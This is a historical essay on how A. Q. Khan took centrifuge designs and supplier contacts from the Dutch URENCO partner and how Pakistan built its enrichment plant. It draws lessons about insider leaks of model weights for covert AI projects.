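# The A. Q. Khan network: how one insider's knowledge fed secret nuclear programs, and what it suggests about secret AI projects

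## Background: enriching uranium and the knowledge it takes

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm, a subcontractor to a European consortium that enriched uranium for power stations. In 1975 he returned to Pakistan with designs for the consortium's gas centrifuges and a list of its suppliers. He used them to build a plant that, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), produced the fuel for Pakistan's first nuclear bomb. From the late 1980s he also sold centrifuge parts and drawings to Iran, North Korea and Libya through the suppliers, middlemen and front companies that together formed the Khan network. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that by March 2004 Khan had admitted to selling nuclear know-how for profit.

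Khan was an insider, someone whose job gives legitimate access to the knowledge, people or systems that a secret program needs. The programs he served were covert, meaning that the states behind them hid them to avoid being stopped under a treaty or law, or by a rival. How much one insider can give a covert program, and what the program must supply for itself, depends on which parts of making a uranium bomb are hard.

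### Why enrichment is the main obstacle

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238. The other 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which is fissile, meaning its atoms split readily when a neutron strikes them and enough of them together can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to about 5 percent for most of today's power reactors and to about 90 percent for a weapon. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass, as the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*.

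A state can also build a bomb from plutonium, which it makes in a reactor. Oelrich and Barzashka write in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* that plutonium has in practice been easier to produce than weapon-grade uranium, but that a plutonium bomb is much more complex to design and build. The simplest uranium bomb is easy to make once someone has the material, but for decades only rich, technically advanced countries could manage the industrial effort of producing weapon-grade uranium. Centrifuges made that effort much smaller, which made the easier bomb available to states that could never have afforded the older plants.

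Enrichment was the bottleneck for the first uranium bomb, but bomb design can also be difficult. The physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project expected the material to be the hard part and design to be a small job, but their laboratory at Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi retell this history in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* to show how far physicists underrated engineering. Much of the trouble, however, came from plutonium. The United States used its first uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever testing the design because, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, it could not produce enough uranium-235 for a second one before January 1946.

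### What a centrifuge does

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride gas, and the spin drives the heavier molecules towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Separate streams carry off the enriched and depleted gas.

A single centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly and handles only a trickle of gas, so engineers connect centrifuges in cascades. Machines in series each enrich the gas a little further, and machines in parallel increase the output. Producing enough material for one bomb in a year takes hundreds or thousands of centrifuges, depending on the model. All of them have to spin continuously without breaking, which The Christian Science Monitor's reporters called simple in theory and highly difficult in practice.

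The older method, gaseous diffusion, separates so little at each step that the plant has to put the gas through thousands of steps, recompressing it after each one. This took huge amounts of electricity. Oelrich and Barzashka point out that the Manhattan Project put its first diffusion plant in the Tennessee Valley because nowhere else in the country could supply the power. Diffusion plants were also so large that satellites could hardly miss one.

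A centrifuge plant is compact and may use a tenth of the power or less. Wood and colleagues compare its power use per unit of floor area to that of an average food-services building. It also leaks so little gas that inspectors have no practical way to find it by its emissions unless they already know roughly where to look. Kemp writes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that a centrifuge plant able to make one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and that it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014 (quoted in Milan 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*).

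### From machines to weapons per year

Analysts measure enrichment effort in separative work units, or SWU. An SWU measures how much sorting of heavy from light atoms a job requires, not how much energy it uses. The number of SWU depends on the quantity of product and on the concentrations of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste. A job takes the same number of SWU on any type of machine, so analysts can use the unit to compare machines and plants of every design.

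Holdren works through the case of a weapon. Turning natural uranium into one kilogram at 93 percent takes 202 SWU, if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. An implosion bomb, the more efficient of the two basic designs, needs in the range of 25 kilograms. Multiplying the two gives 5,050 SWU, or roughly 5,000 for one weapon. The number of weapons a plant could fuel in a year is then:

(number of machines × SWU per machine per year) ÷ 5,000

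Output per machine varies widely. Pakistan's first two models, the P-1 and P-2, both derived from designs that Khan saw in the Netherlands. In a paper on Iran's version of the P-2, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Pakistan's P-1 produced about 2 SWU a year and its P-2 about 5 (ISIS 2008). Holdren gives 50 for a typical modern commercial machine, and only 0.8 to 1 for Iran's oldest generation, which descends from the P-1.

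| Centrifuge | SWU per machine per year | Machines for one weapon a year | Source of output figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's oldest generation | 0.8–1 | 5,000–6,250 | Holdren |
| P-1, in Pakistan | about 2 | about 2,500 | ISIS |
| P-2 | about 5 | about 1,000 | ISIS |
| Modern commercial machine | 50 | about 100 | Holdren |

ISIS counts 3,000 P-1s or 1,200 P-2s, either of which provides 6,000 SWU and leaves a margin over the bare minimum. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western intelligence agencies estimated Pakistan's capacity before 1992 at 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year, which would be enough for about two or three weapons annually.

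These calculations give a theoretical capacity, and a real plant with crashed or idle machines would produce less. The results also depend on the assumptions. The cruder gun-type bomb needs about 50 kilograms, so it requires twice as many SWU. A program with plenty of natural uranium can leave more uranium-235 in the waste and so need less separative work. The gap between Iran's oldest machines and Pakistan's P-1s suggests that a machine's output depends on more than its design, though the two figures come from different estimates.

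Holdren also found that enriching natural uranium to the 5 percent level used in power reactors takes about 71 percent of the separative work needed to produce a kilogram of 93 percent uranium. So anyone who makes reactor fuel in quantity has already done most of the enrichment work for a bomb.

### URENCO

The designs that Khan copied belonged to URENCO, a British, Dutch and German company with a civilian purpose. In the late 1960s Western Europe was planning many nuclear power stations and did not want to depend on the United States for their fuel. The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, and their industrial partners founded URENCO the following year.

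The three governments knew that the technology could be used to make nuclear weapons. The *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (UK Government, 1971) committed them to exploit the process "on a commercial basis" and to apply a common policy on classified information. A joint committee, which decided unanimously, had to consider any transfer of that information outside the three countries. The governments also promised that nothing arising from the collaboration would help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and that the joint enterprises would not produce weapons-grade uranium.

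Oelrich and Barzashka stress that the same machines make reactor fuel and bomb material, and that civilian and military plants differ in how the pipes connect those machines. They estimate that a plant sized to fuel one power reactor could instead produce enough material for about twenty bombs a year. URENCO's engineers were paid to make separation cheap and efficient, with modest use of power, and a covert program would want the same things. A commercial firm therefore came to hold weapons-relevant secrets, which it had to share with partner companies and contractors to do business. The three governments have had to guard the technology ever since, but the Carnegie Endowment (2013) records that agents of Pakistan and Iraq stole it in the 1970s and 1980s.

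Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* traces the P-1 to a Dutch design and the P-2 to a German one. The P-1's origin is not quite settled, because in 2004 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects declared nuclear activities, matched the P-1 to a German machine too.

### What an insider can pass on

Someone in Khan's position can give documents, supplier contacts, finished parts and hands-on skill to a covert program. These differ in how easy they are to transfer and how much work they save the program.

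Knowledge is easiest to pass on in documents. A drawing or a manual costs almost nothing to copy, and the recipient can copy it again for someone else. Such documents can spare engineers years of trying designs that do not work.

With a list of suppliers on paper, a newcomer can find the materials, parts and precision machine tools that centrifuges need. Few companies make these, and a country without that industry has to buy them. Without a list, it must first find out which companies sell each item at a quality good enough for a centrifuge. An insider at a working enrichment project already knows, because the project has paid to test its suppliers.

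A buyer of finished parts doesn't need the skill to make them. Dennis describes how this happens in science generally, using the example of a technique for copying DNA that at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. But someone still has to assemble the parts and run the plant. Iraq was among the most successful buyers of nuclear equipment, but MacKenzie and Spinardi note that its people still needed time to learn to operate what they had bought. In Libya, inspectors who arrived in January 2004 found the centrifuge parts and the machine shop still in their boxes.

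Hands-on skill is the hardest kind of knowledge to hand over because it is mostly tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi gave the standard explanation in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Documents and supplier lists are explicit knowledge, which is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so they can pass between people who never meet. Tacit knowledge has not been put fully into words, and perhaps could not be. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain. People acquire tacit knowledge by practice, usually alongside someone who already has it.

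The best-known evidence of how much a program loses when it has the documents but lacks the skill comes from bomb design. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists set out simply to copy it, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. However, the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, so a lack of skill may not explain the whole delay. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which the United States founded in 1952, is a cleaner comparison. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and their first two tests still failed. But they were deliberately trying unfamiliar designs, which may also have contributed to the failures.

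*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that Iranian engineers had plenty of information and all the materials they needed to build centrifuges, but their machines kept going out of balance and destroying themselves. The technicians were assembling them with bare hands, and the traces of sweat and skin they left were enough to upset the rotor. Nobody had told them to wear gloves, and they worked this out themselves only after losing a number of centrifuges and, Carrigan thinks, probably some weeks.

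A delay of weeks is far from failure, which fits Dennis's conclusion. A program without tacit knowledge fails more often at the start, costs more and takes longer, but the lack of it is unlikely to stop a state with money, time and determination. The delay still matters because it gives other governments a chance to notice and respond.

An insider who moves to the covert program brings some of the skill that documents can't convey. But one person has practised only part of the work, and a plant needs a whole staff. Carrigan finds that successful nuclear programs almost never recruited that staff from foreign weapons scientists. They relied on their own nationals, many of whom had trained abroad and come home. Khan fits this pattern, as presumably did many of the engineers he would need. The state had to supply those engineers, the money, the uranium and an organization able to run a large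 industrial project.

In AI, an insider might similarly take model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with the file and enough computers can run) or algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how for building better models, held in code, documents and people's heads). A covert project would still need compute, the specialized chips and data centers that train and run AI models. If governments ever agreed on or imposed a pause, a halt or limit on developing more capable AI, the pause's success would depend partly on how far a covert project could get with what insiders brought it. The Khan network is one of the best-documented cases of insider knowledge feeding secret programs.

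## 1972 to 1975: how Khan obtained the designs in the Netherlands

Khan left Pakistan in 1961, studied in West Berlin, took a degree in metallurgical engineering at Delft in the Netherlands, and finished a doctorate at Leuven in Belgium in 1972. In May of that year he joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). FDO worked for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in URENCO. In his first job on centrifuges, Khan was to help strengthen the metal parts of UCN's centrifuges.

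### From hiring to departure

The first safeguard was vetting. In a January 2006 debate on the affair in the lower house of the Dutch parliament, interior minister Johan Remkes defended the check on Khan by the standards of its time. He said that even in 2006, information at that classification level would normally have required only a search of existing records. The Dutch security service (then the BVD) had also asked its Belgian counterpart about Khan and learned nothing. But a records search finds only what someone has already recorded, and by 1972 Khan had probably done nothing that would have led anyone to create a record.

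The economic affairs minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, added that until the early 1970s nobody saw centrifuges as a proliferation danger. His claim is hard to reconcile with the non-proliferation promise in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo.

On 8 May 1972, within a week of starting work, Khan visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo. He lacked the clearance the plant was supposed to require, but his employers at the contractor FDO agreed to this visit and many later ones. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began to monitor Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he was asking for technical information unrelated to his own projects. Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister in 2006, dated the start of the case to 1975, and Remkes refused to discuss the BVD's operations in public. If Laufer is right, the service watched Khan for about three years while his access grew.

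India carried out its first nuclear test on 18 May 1974. In September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Vetting when Khan was hired could not have caught this, because the test that probably prompted his offer came two years later. Nobody seems to have looked at his position again after the test.

Late in 1974, UCN asked Khan to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and the G-2, into Dutch. Laufer dates this request after Khan's letter to Bhutto. Khan's work as a metallurgist for a subcontractor did not require him to know two complete foreign designs, but UCN needed a translator and left him unsupervised with the documents for 16 days.

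Khan also took documents home, according to a secret report that an interdepartmental working group wrote for the Dutch government in 1979. The investigative radio program Argos obtained a copy and quoted from it in a press release, *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005). FDO needed English versions of some reports on how to manufacture centrifuge parts, and it accepted Khan's offer to have his wife translate them. He carried the reports home, although some were classified as confidential. Rules on handling classified papers existed, but FDO had set them aside to save itself trouble. FDO's security inspector, who was also its head of personnel, later drew up a list of the reports that the couple had translated.

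By August 1975 Pakistan was buying from URENCO's suppliers. S. A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for equipment that controls centrifuge motors. People reportedly noticed Khan asking suspicious questions at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland. In October FDO moved him off enrichment work. Donner told parliament that a security official from the Ministry of Economic Affairs had prompted the move, and that a limited inquiry at the time had found no grounds for going further. He said prosecutors needed firm signs of a crime, and a suspicion that someone was gathering information was not enough.

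The transfer was the only safeguard that worked at all. It cut Khan off from new secrets, but it came too late to affect what he had already learned or copied, and he remained an FDO employee with friends in the company.

Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975. His colleagues apparently thought he was going on holiday, and FDO kept him on its staff until March 1976. A lawyer who later defended FDO recalled that the company had sent parts to Pakistan at Khan's request while it believed he was on leave. Neither FDO nor the government treated his departure as a warning, although the government had judged him too risky for secret work two months earlier.

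### What he took with him

Laufer writes that Khan left with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Nobody seriously disputes that he took the supplier contacts, but Brinkhorst told parliament that Khan had "probably" taken no blueprints and had mostly reconstructed what he had seen. The minister argued that no sign of stolen blueprints had emerged since 1979, and that Khan would not have needed to keep asking former colleagues for details if he had everything.

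Those requests show that Khan's collection had gaps, but he could still have had many of the drawings. Direct testimony also contradicts Brinkhorst's version. Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, told officials in 1976 that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. If that is true, drawings had already left the building. Farah Karimi, the Green member of parliament who had pressed for the debate, said that IAEA inspectors in Iran had found drawings that matched what Khan took from the Netherlands. Brinkhorst denied that the IAEA had any such information.

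In the version of its report that the government gave parliament in 1980, the working group said it could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power. But it found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive enrichment knowledge through him, and thought this had saved Pakistan a lot of time, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, an online archive of Dutch nuclear history. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2005) released the main text of the secret version 25 years later, with names blacked out.

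The secret version also contains evidence about the origin of the P-1, on which sources disagree. Laufer derives the P-1 from the German G-1 and the P-2 from the German G-2. Iran Watch agrees about the P-2 but traces the P-1 to a Dutch design. The candidate for that design is the 4M, which Argos describes as the most modern type of centrifuge in 1979. The working group concluded that Khan had been able to gather all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge and might have seen drawings of the 4M. According to a handwritten list attached to the report, his assignments on the 4M included research on metals, work on the drive and on welds in the pipes between machines, and, from 1975, translating manufacturing reports.

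This list proves that Khan worked on the 4M and handled reports about it. It doesn't prove that he had a complete design, although Argos took it as proof that he had the 4M technology. The rest of the case comes from the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reviewed what the IAEA and American intelligence had collected on the programs in Iran and Libya. In January 2005 he concluded in the trade journal *Nuclear Fuel* that both countries had received 4M know-how through Pakistan. Since both sides agree that the P-2 was German, the Dutch 4M would have to be the P-1.

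A Dutch origin is therefore better supported than a German one. It fits Khan's documented work and a comparison with equipment found abroad, while Laufer gives no basis for naming the G-1. But the IAEA matched the P-1 to a German machine in 2004, so the question remains open. The origin matters for judging the theft because the Dutch government had long maintained that Khan had only outdated versions of the technology. Its 1980 report to parliament did not mention the 4M.

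### Frits Veerman's warnings

Veerman is often remembered as the man who clearly told his employer that Khan was a spy while there was still time to stop him. In the 2006 debate, Krista van Velzen, a Socialist member of parliament, said that Veerman had repeatedly reported his suspicions to FDO's management and that the world would have been better off if someone had listened.

The official chronology is different. It comes from the Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo in which lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry examined whether the state had harmed him. They treated the following events as established:

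- In 1975 Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. When nothing happened, he called again. The lawyers could not establish whether he named Khan.
- In 1976, as a passenger in his supervisor's car, he expressed surprise that a foreign colleague was coming into contact with enrichment information for which he himself had needed a security check. He kept his remarks general because he knew that the supervisor and Khan got on well.
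- In September 1976, when it was clear that Khan was not coming back, the parent company's management invited Veerman to a meeting. There he reported his suspicions in detail, with a BVD officer in the room.

At that meeting he described the request to photograph drawings. He also said he had been offered a free ticket to Pakistan several times, and that people at Khan's house had seemed to expect him to give them information about the centrifuge project.

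Veerman gave conflicting accounts of when he warned his superiors. In July 1979 he told the BVD that he had informed them in 1976. Eleven months later he told the police in Hilversum that he had alerted them while Khan was still at FDO. Only the second account supports the popular story. The 1976 date suits the officials who failed to act, but the Dutch whistleblowers authority, which ruled in Veerman's favor in 2020, also dates the specific report to September 1976.

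The written record from the time is sparse, though. The BVD's successor has only part of a note about the September meeting, and someone wrote on it in 1984 that no proper report of the conversation could be found. The surviving evidence suggests fairly consistently that Veerman did raise an alarm in 1975, probably before Khan left, but did so anonymously and perhaps without naming anyone, and that he gave a clear warning only nine months after Khan had gone.

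If the company had taken the September report seriously, it still could not have kept the designs in the Netherlands, but it could have brought the investigation forward by almost three years. Donner told parliament that firm evidence appeared only in 1979, when it emerged that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant, and that prosecutors could not act on information that had never reached them. But a BVD officer had heard Veerman's account in 1976. The partner governments also seem to have heard late. Hansard (1980) records that in January 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years to tell London about the breach.

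In the summer of 1977, Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of items that were state secrets. Veerman later told the BVD that he had been asked several times to hand over the letter, and had heard that it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got it and that it would be better to burn it. He refused to hand it over. That October, FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job on 1 July 1978.

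Two official bodies later examined Veerman's dismissal. In 1986 the National Ombudsman, who was investigating the BVD's conduct, found that the dismissal did not follow directly from the information Veerman had given the BVD. The whistleblowers authority, which looked at the employer, found it plausible that FDO had dismissed him because of what he had reported to the company, and recognized him as a whistleblower. Both findings can be right, since they concern reports to different organizations.

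Veerman also claimed that the BVD and the police had questioned him about 30 times and intimidated him. The interior ministry found records of three conversations with the BVD and one with the police, and no sign of pressure, but many archives from that time no longer exist. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about the case, found that details in Veerman's accounts had shifted over the years. Van Delft doubted that taking Veerman seriously would have stopped Khan, but thought better intelligence work by the BVD might have. Veerman died in February 2021. In a 2022 letter to parliament, *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie*, interior minister Kajsa Ollongren expressed deep regret that Veerman had waited so long for recognition, but offered no compensation because she could not establish that the state had harmed him.

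### Did the CIA ask the Dutch to let him go?

In August 2005 the former prime minister Ruud Lubbers offered a different explanation for Dutch inaction. He told Argos that the CIA had twice wanted the Netherlands to leave Khan alone. The first time was in 1975, when Lubbers was minister of economic affairs. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted him as saying that American intelligence "preferred not to arrest the man but to let him go" so that it could follow him and learn more. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reports that the Americans suggested that blocking Khan's access to URENCO would be enough. The second time was in the mid-1980s, when Lubbers was prime minister and the Dutch could have put Khan on trial again.

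Donner rejected this in the 2006 debate. He said the transcript showed Lubbers only speculating that foreign services might have interfered, and that intelligence services did not call on ministers of economic affairs. After 1982, when Lubbers became prime minister, the prosecution was already under way, so there was no inaction to explain. Remkes said the Dutch service knew of no American request to let Khan go. He confirmed that it had been in contact with foreign services about the affair, but would not say which ones.

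Donner's rebuttal has weaknesses. The official who had Khan moved in October 1975 came from the Ministry of Economic Affairs, which Lubbers then headed, so Lubbers could easily have known about the case. The Dutch also did that autumn exactly what Lubbers says the Americans suggested. Lubbers's second claim is about the decision not to start a new trial after the first one collapsed in 1985, so Donner doesn't rebut it by pointing out that the first prosecution began before Lubbers became prime minister.

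However, the evidence for the claim is little more than one man's memory after 20 to 30 years. The Dutch may have moved Khan simply because they lacked proof of a crime, as Donner said. Lubbers's own words about the second occasion are weaker than the headlines. He said he had thought at the time that the final word "was not in The Hague but in Washington", which describes an assumption as much as a request. Laufer writes that American officials twice talked the Dutch out of an arrest, but he places this in the late 1970s and early 1980s, names no source, and published a month after the broadcast. Van Velzen told parliament that former CIA employees had confirmed American involvement, but he didn't name them. No published Dutch document shows a request from the CIA. The 1975 claim is credible because of the post Lubbers held, but it is unproven, and the claim about the 1980s is weaker. There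 is better evidence that in later years, after Khan had become a seller, Western services chose to watch him rather than stop him.

### The trial and the missing file

Prosecutors decided in February 1981 to bring Khan to court, but they issued no arrest warrant because Pakistan would not extradite him. On 14 November 1983 the Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. The Rijksarchiefinspectie's *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005), an investigation by the state archives inspectorate, gives the charge as taking secret information, while Kernenergie in Nederland describes the crime as an attempt to obtain it. If the crime was only an attempt, the verdict would not show that Khan obtained anything. The authorities also prosecuted FDO and another Dutch company, Van Doorne's Transmissie, and courts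 acquitted both in 1984.

Khan appealed, and on 28 March 1985 the appeal court annulled the conviction because the summons had gone to an address where he was not living. The judges did not rule on whether he was guilty. According to the inspectorate, the prosecutors dropped the case that August, but Donner and Kernenergie in Nederland date the final decision to 1986. In 2006 Donner defended dropping the case on the grounds that Pakistan would still not hand Khan over and that a new summons might also fail to reach him.

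Khan's later travels make this less convincing. The Dutch had declared him an unwelcome foreigner, but they let him visit at least three times on humanitarian grounds, and in December 1988 they detained and expelled him. They could have handed him a summons each time. Even the first visits may have come too late for a trial, though, since Donner said in 2006 that the time limit for prosecution had passed but did not say when. Argos' *Rol Nederland bij ontwikkeling atoombom Midden-Oosten* adds that Khan entered the country again in 1992 with the help of the head of the BVD, against the government's wishes.

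In January 2004 two of the judges who had convicted Khan, Anita Leeser and F. G. Bauduin, asked to see the court file, but the archivist could not find it. He first remembered that the chief prosecutor's office had borrowed it in the mid-1990s and perhaps never returned it. A month later he concluded that the archive must have destroyed it under the normal rules. Leeser spoke publicly about the missing file in September 2005, shortly after the Lubbers interview. Dawn quoted her as saying, "We just don't lose things like that." She suspected that someone had lost the file on purpose at the CIA's request.

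The inspectorate found that files could disappear from the archive without anyone intending it. Staff handled about 30,000 loan requests a year with no central register of what was out, and in 1998 they had stopped recording what they destroyed. They also routinely destroyed whole years of dropped cases, and had probably stored Khan's file with them. The inspectors thought it was a mistake to treat the file as a dropped case, because its core qualified for permanent preservation. They concluded that the archive had possibly destroyed the file, but they could not rule out other explanations. They had examined record-keeping rather than motives, so they neither confirmed nor refuted Leeser's suspicion.

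Officials have since described the file's loss with more certainty than the inspectors did. Donner told parliament that the archive had destroyed the file in the regular way, then corrected this to "probably" when Van Velzen challenged him. In 2022 Ollongren wrote that its destruction had been known since 2005. The 1983 judgment and the 1985 ruling survive, but any record of what Veerman told the investigating judge in February 1983 has disappeared with the rest of the file.

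## 1975 to 1987: how Pakistan turned the designs into a working plant

Pakistan was already trying to build a bomb when Khan offered his help. In 1972, after Pakistan lost a war with India, Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had secretly decided to build one. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission planned to use plutonium and wanted to buy a French reprocessing plant to extract it from used reactor fuel. Its chairman was Munir Ahmad Khan, an engineer who was no relation of A. Q. Khan and later became his rival.

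Bhutto passed Khan's letter of September 1974 to Munir Khan, who had S. A. Butt at the embassy in Belgium confirm that the writer worked on centrifuges. After meeting Khan that winter, Munir Khan recommended a secret centrifuge project. David Albright writes in *Peddling Peril* that the Commission put a 33-year-old, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, in charge of it and made Butt its buyer in Europe. Other teams began work on uranium hexafluoride and on the design of a uranium bomb. Pakistan therefore had a state organization ready to use Khan's information while he was still at FDO.

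### The first orders

In August 1975 Butt telephoned Emerson Electric Industrial Controls, an American-owned company, about inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors. He said he worked for a well-known Belgian nuclear company. Emerson's staff became suspicious because a Dutch firm had developed this type of inverter specially for URENCO, and the Belgian company had no known use for it. They asked the Dutch firm, which could not explain the order either, and UCN heard about it. That autumn a French company received an order from the Pakistani embassy in Brussels and recognized that it was based on a particular UCN report. UCN concluded that Khan was probably connected to the order.

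Two suppliers reported Pakistani orders before Khan left the Netherlands, and their reports helped get him moved to other work. But according to Albright, the Dutch did not tell the British and German governments about the breach, although the treaty obliged them to, so neither government had any reason to watch for further orders.

Khan then brought home his list of nearly 100 companies. He later wrote that if Pakistan had tried to make the parts itself, it would have lost an enormous amount of time and the project would have failed early. Khan liked to stress the value of his own contacts, but Albright agrees with him on this point. Pakistani industry could not produce the specialized metals, and it lacked the equipment and technicians to make precise parts.

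Albright also writes that the Commission based the P-1 on a Dutch machine because it was considerably easier to build than the German ones. He says Khan had detailed designs of two Dutch centrifuges, the SNOR and the CNOR. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Dutch investigation identified the copied design as the CNOR/SNOR. If that is right, the P-1 came from a Dutch design, but not from the more advanced 4M, which Khan had also worked on.

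### Khan's own laboratory

Khan joined the Commission in 1976 and soon quarreled with its leaders. In July Bhutto gave him independent control of enrichment, and on 31 July he founded a laboratory solely for that work. The laboratory built its plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. In 1981 Pakistan's president renamed the laboratory Khan Research Laboratories (KRL).

Laufer dates Pakistan's first enrichment of uranium to 4 April 1978, a little over two years after Khan's return. In letters that Canadian police seized in 1980, Khan described an early success to Aziz Abdul Khan, a Pakistani-Canadian engineer. The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb* quotes A. Q. Khan as calling 4 June 1978 "a historical day" on which the machine first gave "the right product". Either one source has the month wrong or he was describing a later test. In both cases, the laboratory had working centrifuges by the spring of 1978.

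A plant took much longer to build than a single machine. Albright estimates that Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon in 1983, and Laufer says the mid-1980s. Pakistan thus needed about two years to turn drawings and supplier contacts into a working machine, and at least five more to get enough machines working to fuel a bomb.

### What the designs left out

Declassified records suggest that American analysts overrated what Khan had brought home. In January 1979 they judged that Pakistan had probably acquired all the designs, plans and expertise critical to running the plant. But Khan had not obtained the designs that Dutch engineers used to stop centrifuges from vibrating too much and crashing, according to *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University.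 He and his colleagues had to solve that problem themselves.

The site caused other difficulties. *South Asia's Distinctive Arms Race*, an Arms Control Today review of Feroz Khan's book *Eating Grass*, reports that an earthquake in September 1981 crashed 4,000 centrifuges at Kahuta. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, interviewed many of the program's scientists and officers for the book. KRL's scientists and army engineers redesigned the beds under the machines, but another earthquake in 1983 still destroyed hundreds. At about 2 SWU a year each, 4,000 P-1s could enrich enough uranium for more than one weapon a year, so the first earthquake may have set Pakistan back more than any single export refusal by a Western government. The drawings from the Netherlands were unlikely to help with this problem, because strong earthquakes are rare there.

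Khan was a metallurgist and could not do all this work himself. His letters mention a Dr. Mirza, who had gone to the United States for training on a control room, and other Pakistani colleagues who traveled with him to buy materials. He tried to recruit dozens of Pakistani scientists living abroad. One of them, Aziz Khan, turned him down but sent scientific literature and spent his vacations training young engineers at the laboratory.

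Khan also brought in foreigners as a way of getting tacit knowledge that the stolen documents did not contain. In June 1978 he wrote that Japanese visitors would come the following month and supervise the work. A German team came for five days that summer, and he expected a friend from Kuwait with 15 years' experience to take care of the generators. KRL also bought some tacit knowledge along with the equipment and got some from Pakistanis who had trained abroad.

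The Pakistani state made this possible. Albright estimates that Bhutto's gamble on Khan required hundreds of millions of dollars. Libya helped pay for the nuclear program, and estimates of its contribution range from $100 million to $500 million. Army officers bought equipment abroad, and other buyers worked under diplomatic cover. General Zia ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto in July 1977 and had him hanged in April 1979, but kept the laboratory going.

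Zia protected the project from foreign governments too. In January 1979 the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, showed him satellite photographs of Kahuta. Zia called the idea of a secret plant there "absolutely ridiculous" and offered to let American experts visit any site they chose. When Hummel tried to take up the offer, the Foreign Ministry refused. In June the French ambassador had an aide drive him past the plant. Pakistani security men followed the two men and beat them severely.

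### Why companies and customs officers let the orders through

Many of the purchases were legal. The main exporting countries had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose "trigger list" named goods that members could export only under IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to keep nuclear goods in civilian use. The list covered equipment made specifically for nuclear use but left out dual-use goods such as inverters, which also have ordinary industrial uses.

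Pakistan also bought the plant piece by piece, so a single order revealed little. Emerson's staff had caught Butt in 1975 only because they happened to know who normally used that type of inverter, and the company still became a supplier. NonPro Archive's *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023) describes a British government file on Pakistan's purchase of inverters from Emerson in 1977 and its attempt to buy more.

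Dutch officials revealed further gaps in February 1979, when an American team visited The Hague. According to the State Department's cable on the meeting, *US-Dutch Bilateral on Pakistan Nuclear Program* (1979), they said that existing rules covered the goods of concern and that policing was fairly easy because only a few firms dealt in them. But they admitted there were gray areas. The government could not stop a company from selling engineering advice, even for a sensitive nuclear plant, unless the information was classified or the company had links to the Dutch centrifuge program. The officials had also never heard of the Dutch company that the Americans suspected.

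At the same meeting, the officials disclosed that Pakistani buyers had approached Dutch firms in late 1976 and early 1977 for centrifuge parts and one complete machine. The Dutch government had known about the approaches for two years, but they were news to the Americans. The officials said no firm had supplied anything, but Laufer writes that Pakistan got many of its components from Dutch companies that Khan knew.

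Exporting governments had commercial reasons not to examine sales to Pakistan more closely. West Germany thought its controls were good enough and did not want to risk losing export business, although Pakistan had already made significant purchases of dual-use technology there. The Nation counts hundreds of companies in at least 20 countries among Pakistan's suppliers, so if one refused, Khan could often try another.

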